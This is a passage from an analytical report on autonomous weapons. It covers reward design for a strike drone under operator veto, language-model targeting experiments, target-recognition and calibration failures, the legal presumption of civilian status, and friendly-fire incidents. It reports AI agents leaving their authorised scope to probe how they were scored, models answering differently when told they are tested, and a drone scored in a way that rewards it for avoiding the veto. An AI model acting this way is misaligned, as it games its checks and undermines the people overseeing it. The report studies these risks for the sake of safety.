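Side-effect penalties are also a poor fit for weapons, whose task is to cause destruction. A strict penalty may forbid every attack, and a valuable enough target can outweigh a mild penalty, as with the weighted sums described earlier. The designers must also choose a baseline for measuring side effects. If they use what would have happened if the drone had done nothing, then saving a town from a launcher counts as a very large side effect.

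A more direct approach is to remove the reward for avoiding a veto by giving the drone the same 10 points for a vetoed site as for a destroyed one. Obeying would then score 70 + 30 = 100, more than any other option in the table. This fixes the problem in Hamilton's story, at least in theory, but the two rewards have to be equal. If a vetoed site earned 11 points, the drone would gain by proposing attacks that the operator was sure to refuse.

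Compensation also gives the drone no reason to keep the veto working. If its radio broke and it could still destroy all ten sites, it would still score 100, so it would gain nothing by repairing the radio or warning anyone. Compensation makes the drone accept a veto but doesn't improve its goal, so when the enemy jams the link and no veto arrives, its score again leaves out the people beside the three sites.

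### Scores that researchers have used

Researchers have trained simulated commanders with reward functions much like the one in the example. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a project that turned the computer game StarCraft II into a battle between a Blue and a Red force. The software earned 10 points for crossing a dry river bed and 10 for each Red unit destroyed. It received a 10-point penalty for retreating and for each Blue unit lost.

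The researchers also used OpSim, a military planning simulator. Destroying an enemy unit added 1 point to the software's score and losing a friendly one subtracted 1, with damage counting for half a point. At every step, the software also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between its forces and their goal. Neither published score refers to civilians, and neither does the list of what the software could observe in OpSim.

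The training worked by its own measure. After 212,000 simulated battles in OpSim, the learned commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, while a commander following rules written by military experts lost about 4. It also destroyed more enemy units, 8.4 instead of 5.4. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal units and keeping the vulnerable ones out of battle.

These experiments in planning battles simulated no civilians, so they can't show software harming them. If someone reused such a score where civilians were present, a unit that waited 10 kilometres from its goal for 100 steps while a village emptied would lose 10 points, as many as the software gains by destroying ten enemy units. Because the score penalises delay but not civilian deaths, training would push the software to attack before the villagers had left.

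The researchers found that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator and learn unrealistic behaviour that nobody intended. This kind of problem also arises outside simulated battles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test went outside their authorised scope to look for information about how their scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

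### What language models choose to strike

Developers train language models, such as those behind chatbots, on text and on judgements of their answers. Experiments in which these models choose targets show how a general-purpose model weighs a target against civilians when it has no written rules for doing so. They don't test Hamilton's argument, because nobody rewarded the models for destroying targets.

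Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war among six fictional countries. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30 and could also send messages. Half the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets, and "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations. The list made the consequences clear; for example, the entry for bombing a refugee camp mentioned extensive civilian harm.

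All three models chose civilian targets in some of their 30 simulations.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 0% | 12.7% |

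Civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA, given that six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. They are still notable because misidentification can't explain them. The models had information that the target was a hospital or a school and selected it anyway. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, at 15 to 17 per simulation, and their number didn't differ significantly between models. These strikes may be lawful, depending on the circumstances.

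The rise over time matters most for a weapon on a long mission. A test of single decisions, or of the first few turns, would have found almost no civilian strikes by GPT-4o or Gemini. The experiment doesn't show what caused the rise. The models may have been retaliating for earlier strikes, or they may have gradually lost their initial restraint.

Drinkall warns that the set-up probably influenced the results, because half the options on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The country descriptions may have encouraged it too, since in one of them the attacker sees military dominance as the clearest path to security. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers given the same list would have bombed a school. Drinkall also assigned each type of civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks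 with high death tolls. These figures are rough, and the paper gives 86 expected deaths for a refugee camp in one table and 64 in another.

Newer models did better on a test with explicit legal questions, though size made a large difference. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Some scenarios involved human shields or military targets next to protected buildings. A model's score was how often its recommendation complied with the law when a legal limit applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 percent, and the three large models with openly available weights scored between 76 and 82 percent. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 percent, and often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

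The small models matter more for an aircraft that has lost its radio link, because it can't consult a large model in a distant data centre. Engineers often shrink a model further by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this, the weakest model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Even the compressed models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to decide, longer than the 5-second limit the researchers had set for combat.

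Missing and contradictory information also made decisions worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its tactics with no information removed, 0.74 when the researchers deleted 40 percent of the sentences, and 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the tactical details with conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. When details of the terrain and nearby civilians were missing, they often just compared the number of troops on each side. But the score for tactics covers targets, forces, timing and the survival of friendly troops, and leaves out civilian harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many more plans were unlawful when information was poor.

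The compliance figures also need some caution because language models did the scoring. Military lawyers wrote the checklists, but the three judges were among the nine models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89 percent of the time on average. That level of agreement is good enough to distinguish a compliance rate of 92 percent from one of 31 percent, but not to rank models a few points apart.

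Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average answer from 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 afterward.

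Most of this change came from the models giving less weight to success and public support, rather than from greater concern for civilians. The relative weight of civilian victims hardly changed on average. Starting a war is a very different decision from attacking a launcher, and few tests are so clearly identified as tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which complies 92 percent of the time in a test will comply as often on a mission.

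*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a task closer to a weapon's work, a simulated perimeter defence. Teams of language models had to stop four intruders while a bird and two civilian drones flew through the same airspace. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lowered the priority of birds or dropped them as targets more often than it did with civilian drones.

The system's design limited the effect of a correct judgement. When the models had little authority, giving an object low priority halved the value of pursuing it but did not cancel the pursuit. The researchers chose that figure. A defender could therefore remain assigned to chase a drone that a model had recognised as civilian. Even when a language model makes the judgement, the outcome may depend on a weight that someone else set.

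### How far this applies to weapons in service

Most autonomous weapons in service are much simpler than any of these systems. They follow instructions that engineers wrote, and choose among a few actions. The Phalanx gun can fire at an incoming object or hold fire, but it has no action that would stop the sailor watching it from vetoing a shot. It also doesn't learn from its hits, so it can't learn to avoid vetoes. The reply to Hamilton's story is convincing for weapons like this.

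It is less convincing about harms that the designers left out. A programmed weapon won't look for ways around its limits, but, like Arkin's ethical governor, it protects only what somebody has written a rule to protect.

A weapon that otherwise follows programmed rules can still go wrong if it includes software trained on a badly chosen score. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise vehicles and score it on the share of images it labels correctly. If 50 of 10,000 images show ambulances, a program that labels every ambulance as a military lorry can still score 99.5 percent. The weapon will then treat ambulances as targets, even though the program can't plan or deceive anyone and the rest of the weapon may follow its instructions perfectly. The engineers can prevent this by penalising those errors more heavily or testing ambulances separately, but only if they think to consider ambulances.

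The reply is even weaker when learned software also plans routes, chooses between targets or decides when to ask for approval, because the software then has more ways to raise its score. Freezing the software before deployment stops it from learning new behaviour in the field, but does not remove any behaviour it learned in the simulator.

Engineers can also put limits outside the learned software, where its score can't affect them. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes unarmed research drones that take commands from a language model. During a flight inside a cage, separate software rejected a command to fly to a point 30 metres outside the permitted area, and the drone held its position and landed normally. The researchers also tested a radio kill switch that works independently of the model. These were single, short demonstrations,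 but they show that a drone can enforce some limits regardless of the model's commands.

In the launcher example, the kill switch stops working when the radio fails. The boundary can keep working without a radio, as long as the aircraft can determine its position, but doesn't protect the houses inside it.

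## What can the weapon know when its sensors and navigation are degraded?

All the decision rules described so far assume that the aircraft can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Once the radio fails, the aircraft has only its sensors, its estimate of its position and the data loaded before take-off. Any of these can be wrong without the software detecting a fault.

### From an image to a target

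Recognition software usually works in two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, calls them detection and classification. Detection finds candidates in the image, and classification gives each one a label, such as "tank", usually with a score between 0 and 1. Other software combines the label with the aircraft's position, map and orders.

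Smoke, rain and darkness remove detail that both stages need, and jamming can hide objects from a radar. A decoy has the features of a real target even in a sharp image. An unfamiliar landscape can cause software errors even when the picture is clear to a person.

Devitt asks when a weapon has enough evidence to justify acting on such a label. She imagines an aircraft that normally identifies targets with its own camera, an operator and outside intelligence. If communications fail and only the camera remains, she writes, the evidence may be too weak and the aircraft may have to withdraw. She also describes a tank crew that receives a falsified video feed showing civilians outside a building while civilians really are there, so the crew's belief is correct only by luck. Testing can miss this problem because a weapon that gets the right answer for a bad reason still passes.

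### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one vehicle in 50 in the valley is military, and that the classifier flags 95 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of civilian ones. Among 1,000 vehicles, it would flag 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

| | Clear sensors | Degraded sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
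| Civilian vehicles flagged | 49 of 980 | 147 of 980 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 28% | 10% |

In the second column, smoke has reduced the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags to 80 percent and raised the share of civilian ones to 15 percent. The general formula is:

share of flagged vehicles that are military = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags, f is the share of civilian vehicles it flags, and b is the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are military.

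How often a flag is right depends as much on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military, as on the classifier. On a front line where half the vehicles are military, the same flag is right 95 percent of the time with clear sensors and 84 percent with degraded ones. If families fleeing the fighting fill the valley's roads and only one vehicle in 500 is military, the flag is right only about 4 percent of the time, even with clear sensors and the same software. A test on the front line would not have revealed this problem.

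A second image can make identification much more reliable. If the classifier's errors on the two images are independent, 88 percent of the vehicles it flags twice with clear sensors are military, and 37 percent with degraded sensors. But errors on the same vehicle are rarely independent. A lorry carrying a long pipe may resemble a launcher in every image, and a good decoy will. If both images mislead the classifier for the same reason, the figure for clear sensors stays at 28 percent, the same as with one image. A different kind of sensor helps more than another image from the same camera, unless a decoy imitates the target on both.

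### What tests of target recognition have found

The best-known public test of radar recognition is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Programs now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 percent of the images. Researchers warned as early as 2004 that programs could score well by using the ground around each vehicle, because the training and test images showed the same terrain.

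Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the vehicle in the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a modern program on what remained. The program still chose the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

He then used a newer set of radar images, showing 40 civilian vehicle models in several kinds of terrain. A program trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8 percent on other images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent on images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Removing the background raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the program there. Choosing among 40 models is harder than separating military from civilian vehicles, and confusing two makes of car would harm nobody. The drop is still a reason to be cautious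 about any accuracy figure reported without a description of where it was measured.

Accuracy also fell as the angle of view moved further from those in the training images. When Shaya tested programs 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, they averaged 57 percent. At 45 degrees, they averaged 26 percent. If a program had seen most models at the test angle, it usually mistook the few it hadn't seen at that angle for ones it had. It identified those few correctly less often than when it had seen no models at that angle. An army is likely to have more images of enemy launchers than of local farm vehicles, so this kind of error could lead a weapon to mistake a tractor for a target.

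Tests using ordinary photographs of military vehicles also show large losses in accuracy. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) gave programs photographs of 18 types of vehicle, from T-72 tanks to army lorries, and covered parts of each picture with grey shapes. One program correctly identified the vehicle in 81 percent of the uncovered pictures. When about 80 percent of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points if the shapes were broad bars and by 60 if they were streaks imitating rain. Fine streaks break up the vehicle's whole outline, while bars leave some parts of it intact.

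The researchers also trained another program on 16 photographs of each type. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88 percent, but they report that its robustness to snow fell from 54 to 36 percent. They calculate robustness by dividing the average accuracy across all amounts of snow by the accuracy on clear pictures, so the average accuracy in snow was about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. The training didn't make the program worse in snow, but it made the score on clear pictures a much poorer guide to performance in snow, which is a danger for a buyer who sees only that score.

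In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested freely available programs that had not been trained on military images. They used new footage from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The programs only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. On a scale where 100 means finding everything with no false alarms, the best scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the scale that also rewards drawing the box around each object precisely, no program reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

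Some of these low scores exaggerate the problem, because the researchers sometimes marked a box drawn around a tank as wrong for leaving out the gun barrel. They conclude that training on military images is still crucial, so an army with a large private collection of them would probably do better. None of these experiments tested a weapon in service, so they can't show how often one would mistake a lorry for a launcher.

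### Why a confidence score doesn't settle the matter

One safeguard is to fire only when the software's confidence is very high. This works if the software is well calibrated, meaning about 90 percent of the labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct.

Calibration can fail even when the sensors work perfectly. If engineers calibrate the classifier in the example on images in which half the vehicles are military, its 95 percent confidence in a flag will be correct for those images. In the valley, where one vehicle in 50 is military, it will still report 95 percent, but only 28 percent of the vehicles it flags will be military. Engineers can correct the score if they know the base rate, but someone has to estimate that rate for each place and time.

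Poor conditions can make a model less accurate while its confidence stays high. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that interpret images, many of them made for satellite pictures, and added simulated cloud and other faults. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent. A rule meant to withhold answers when confidence was low let nearly every answer through because the models remained so confident. Under heavy cloud, one remedy roughly halved the calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it tripled the error on clean images. These were civilian tasks such as classifying land use, so the numbers don't apply to weapons, but a rule that withholds fire at low confidence could fail in the same way.

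Poor calibration under new conditions is common but not inevitable, and it depends partly on the program. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared five programs trained on road scenes in clear daylight. For three of them, all from the same family, the average gap between confidence and correctness stayed below 3 percentage points in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For the fourth, the gap rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain, and for the fifth, it rose from 44 to 58 at night.

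Calibration is measured only on the objects a program reports, so a well-calibrated program can still miss many others. One of the well-calibrated programs found 55 percent of the people in the clear scenes and 36 percent at night. The night scenes came from a different collection of images, so darkness may not explain the whole difference. A weapon with this fault could be right about every person it reported and still undercount the people near the launcher.

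Engineers can readjust confidence scores for new weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in fog in which such a correction improved the scores, but the program still located objects less accurately. With corrected scores, the aircraft would at least hold fire more often, though the correction can't help it find the launcher or the people beside it.

### When the picture is right and the record is wrong

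In the opening hours of the 2026 US war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a school in the city of Minab. Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports almost 170 people killed, most of them children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed and notes that the school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

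According to Recently Heard, an initial examination found that Iran's military had once occupied the building but no longer did. Defence officials told the outlet that the US government had intelligence about the building's conversion into a school, but that this intelligence never reached the people planning the strike.

People choose a Tomahawk's targets, so this was not a failure of machine recognition. A missile could have compared the building with a stored picture and confirmed that it was the one people had chosen, but the record of the building's use would still have been wrong. An aircraft watching the site might have detected children in the yard if they were outdoors when it arrived, but this could have changed the outcome only if its instructions gave that observation priority over the record.

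A navigation fault can have the same effect even when the map is accurate. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors add up the longer it flies. If it is 300 metres from where its software places it, it may misjudge whether a launcher is inside the permitted area or look up the wrong building on its map. It may also apply the wrong base rate, because the commander's estimate that one vehicle in 50 was military was for a particular valley. Comparing the ground below with stored images can reveal the error, unless smoke or snow has hidden the landmarks.

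### Recognising a surrender

A tank looks the same whether or not its crew is fighting. Whether the crew may be attacked depends on their status, which can change in seconds. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is protected from that moment, though his uniform, vehicle and position have not changed.

Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. An Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. An autonomous weapon might have correctly identified the girl, the goats and the radio, and still killed her if it was programmed to attack anyone reporting troop positions. Devitt writes that the law might even have allowed this. Better image recognition would not have given the weapon the soldiers' reason for holding fire.

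*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes training software to recognise wounded and surrendering people from their posture, using ordinary and heat-sensing cameras on drones. The training examples would come from the many combat videos online. The paper, by researchers from German military institutions, reports no test of the idea. It identifies a central difficulty, which is that a soldier lying in ambush may look like one lying wounded, and only the wounded soldier is protected. Posture may also be invisible through smoke or from directly above.

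One proposal is for the software to look for people who are taking part in combat and exclude everyone else, rather than look for the people it should exclude. This is the safer default, because failing to recognise someone would then prevent an attack. But the software would still have to identify fighting, and it could mistake a wounded soldier holding a rifle for one who is still fighting.

### How much doubt should stop an attack?

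Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) applies the same rule to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them to fight. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply.

States disagree about this. The UK has declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the rule doesn't override the duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The exception for protecting troops is weaker for an aircraft with nobody on board, although the launcher may threaten soldiers elsewhere.

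The United States used to reject the presumption. Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* quotes the Pentagon's 2016 legal manual: "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, wrote that it now describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. She added that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) calls the changes significant but says they created confusion about how to apply them.

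People make good-faith assessments, but software needs a probability threshold for firing. One way to set it is to compare the two possible mistakes. If a commander considers destroying a civilian vehicle nine times as bad as letting a real launcher go, the aircraft should fire only when the chance that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 90 percent. At exactly 90 percent, the two risks balance, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If she considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. The law does not specify either ratio. Passing the threshold would settle only what the vehicle is, and proportionality would still have to be assessed.

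For simplicity, this paragraph counts any military vehicle as a target. In the earlier example, one flag then gives a 28 percent probability that the vehicle is a target, far below both thresholds. Two independent flags give 88 percent, just below the lower threshold. Three give more than 99 percent with clear sensors, but only 76 percent with degraded ones. These comparisons assume that the threshold applies to the probability after correction for the base rate. If engineers instead apply a 90 percent threshold to the classifier's uncorrected score of 95 percent, the aircraft attacks on the first flag, and the vehicle is civilian 72 percent of the time.

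A threshold also can't account for doubt that the score doesn't reflect, such as doubt caused by an unfamiliar landscape. A separate rule could make the aircraft hold fire whenever conditions fall outside those in which testers measured its errors. Lehmann and colleagues describe software that checks a model's internal activity, rather than its confidence, for signs that an image is unfamiliar. Holding fire in those conditions would come closer to the legal presumption, because a lack of good evidence would prevent the attack. It would also let real launchers escape on smoky days, and an army that depended on the weapon would be tempted to relax the rule.

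### Emblems that machines can read

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that would mark some protected places by radio and radar as well as by sight. The red cross on a hospital roof is meant for people to see, but a weapon launched from far away may never produce an image that a person checks.

In one scheme, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The approaching weapon uses its own satellite position to locate the source and checks a database for a protected site registered there. It then exchanges a short-range radio message with a tag at the hospital. If everything matches, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

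Most of these steps could fail in the conditions this aircraft faces. Without a link it can't query the database, and with a false position it would look up the wrong place. The researchers suggest referring unclear cases to a person, but that also requires a link. A digital certificate, like the signed file that proves a website's identity, would partly solve this because the weapon could check the signature with a key stored on board. However, it would receive no notice if the issuer cancelled the certificate after take-off. Hinck and colleagues think the ICRC would be the most practical issuer.

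The main objection is that an army could copy the signal to shield an ammunition store. It would gain more from this than from painting a red cross on the roof, because the signal would turn weapons away automatically. The misuse couldn't be photographed, and the attacker might not even learn that its weapon had turned back, so it would have little evidence to support a complaint. Hinck and colleagues raise these problems themselves, and add that an enemy could drown out a real hospital's signal, or that an attacker could switch off the detector and blame a software fault. Certificates make the signal harder to copy and let the issuer withdraw protection from an army that misuses it, but they don't stop anyone placing a genuine transmitter beside a weapons store.

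One proposal for people on the move is to put radio tags on all weapons and treat anyone without a tag as protected. Every country would have to tag every rifle it owns, and a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag.

A machine-readable emblem seems most useful for fixed sites such as hospitals, and only as a reason to hold fire. A missing signal does not show whether a target is lawful, because most civilians, including the families in the houses beside the launcher, would have no emblem.

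## How does it avoid hitting its own side?

The aircraft in the example must also avoid hitting the friendly patrol. Armed forces try to prevent friendly fire, meaning attacks on their own or allied forces, in three main ways. They exchange identification signals, report their positions to one another, and reserve areas and times in which only certain units may move or fire. The first two depend on radio, so the aircraft has the least information about its own side when its link fails.

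### Signals, positions and zones

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an automatic radio exchange in which one side sends a query and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), IFF has five modes. Some use encryption, which makes a false reply harder to produce, so a correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The patrol in the example is on foot and probably carries nothing that would reply.

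Identification friend or foe (IFF) is separate from the command link, so it may still work after that link fails. But an enemy who jams the link may also jam IFF. IFF also needs current codes, which a cut-off unit may not receive.

Position reporting covers ground troops too. Each unit determines its position, usually by satellite navigation, and sends it over a network. The US Army was developing such a system, Blue Force Tracking, when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

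A position report goes out of date quickly once updates stop. If the patrol walks at 4 kilometres an hour, after 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 1 kilometre of its last reported position, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 50 square kilometres. If the aircraft holds fire throughout that circle, it may soon be unable to attack anything in the valley. The commander can shrink the circle by loading the patrol's planned route before take-off, but the patrol then has to keep to that route.

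Reserved zones and times need no radio during the mission. The commander might order the patrol to stay south of the river until six o'clock and let the aircraft attack only north of it, and only before six. The aircraft then needs only an accurate clock and position. But nobody can change the arrangement after the link fails. If the patrol crosses early to help a wounded soldier, the software will still treat the north bank as free of friendly troops.

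Zones can also protect soldiers from a malfunctioning weapon by keeping them out of its reach. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) describes how a semi-autonomous South African cannon killed nine friendly soldiers and wounded 14 in October 2007. Better target identification wouldn't help against a gun that fires when it shouldn't.

### Why silence proves little

An enemy missile never sends a correct IFF reply, but friendly aircraft sometimes fail to reply too. As with the flagged vehicles in the valley, the chance that a contact with no correct reply is friendly depends as much on the share of all contacts that are friendly as on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

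In 30 days of the invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and air defences engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1. The table combines that ratio with invented failure rates for IFF.

| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent friendly aircraft per enemy missile | Chance that a silent object is an enemy missile |
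|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 400 | 0.25% |

An object's failure to reply multiplies the odds that it is hostile by 1 ÷ f, where f is the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. If f is 1 percent, silence raises the odds a hundredfold, but only from 1:4,000 to 1:40. If jamming blocks half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles the odds, and if jamming blocks every reply, silence doesn't change them.

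Other evidence can make up for this. Suppose every enemy missile fits a certain flight profile, only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 does, and 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply regardless of their flight profile. A silent object that fits the profile then has a 96 percent chance of being a missile. If the profile is so broad that one friendly aircraft in ten fits it, the chance falls to 20 percent.

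Pilots learn a similar rule. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members survived. A former US fighter pilot, quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, said that even if their transponders had been off, "that's not a basis to engage those aircraft". He would also have required a sign of hostile intent before firing. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a crewed fighter was probably responsible, so the case may have little to do with automation.

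### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

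During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

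The Royal Air Force inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when they could have focused on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

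The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and little to check the computer's classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had the equipment for encrypted IFF but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the poor connection might have made those codes harder to get.

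The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have classified the Tornado differently if the crew had waited to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that they followed their rules of engagement.

After this, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would take a second look before any launch. The precaution failed in the second incident, when radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher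 fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

Commanders had added a human decision, but the person making it didn't know that readying the launchers would make them fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked clearer in hindsight.

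The Defense Science Board also counted a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. This incident is the closest of the three to this report's example, because an aircraft searching for launchers may find one that belongs to its own side.

### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. But two of its 11 engagements were friendly fire, an 18 percent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls "unacceptable". Operators could not have learned that rate from the system's successes alone. The same two losses amount to about one per 20,000 coalition sorties, which is useful to a pilot judging the risk of a flight,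 but the rate per engagement matters more to an operator about to fire.

The board identified three shortfalls:

- Encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it.
- Air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- Patriot's procedures and software suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. They were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust them.

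It recommended fixing IFF, improving the exchange of information, reserving safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. The corridors would not have depended on the Tornado's faulty transmitter, but planners would have had to account for the Patriot batteries' positions when drawing them. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but these did not take the batteries' positions into account.

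Hawley is less hopeful about operator control. People are bad at staying alert for hours to catch a machine's rare mistakes, and he considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports his point about training. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

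The two views are compatible if extra control comes with extra information. The isolated Patriot crew might have learned about the Tornado from a data link, but not from having another button to press before launch.

### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those the Houthi movement in Yemen was firing at the carrier's group. The first jet's crew ejected before impact and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

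The ship used Aegis, an automated system that tracks objects and controls weapons, but its captain decided to fire. The case is therefore evidence about people relying on faulty identification equipment, not about a machine choosing targets.

According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed in several ways during the voyage, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the network that carries position reports between ships and aircraft, had also been losing its connection. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a three-hour outage that evening. The ship's observers thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" in the tracking system.

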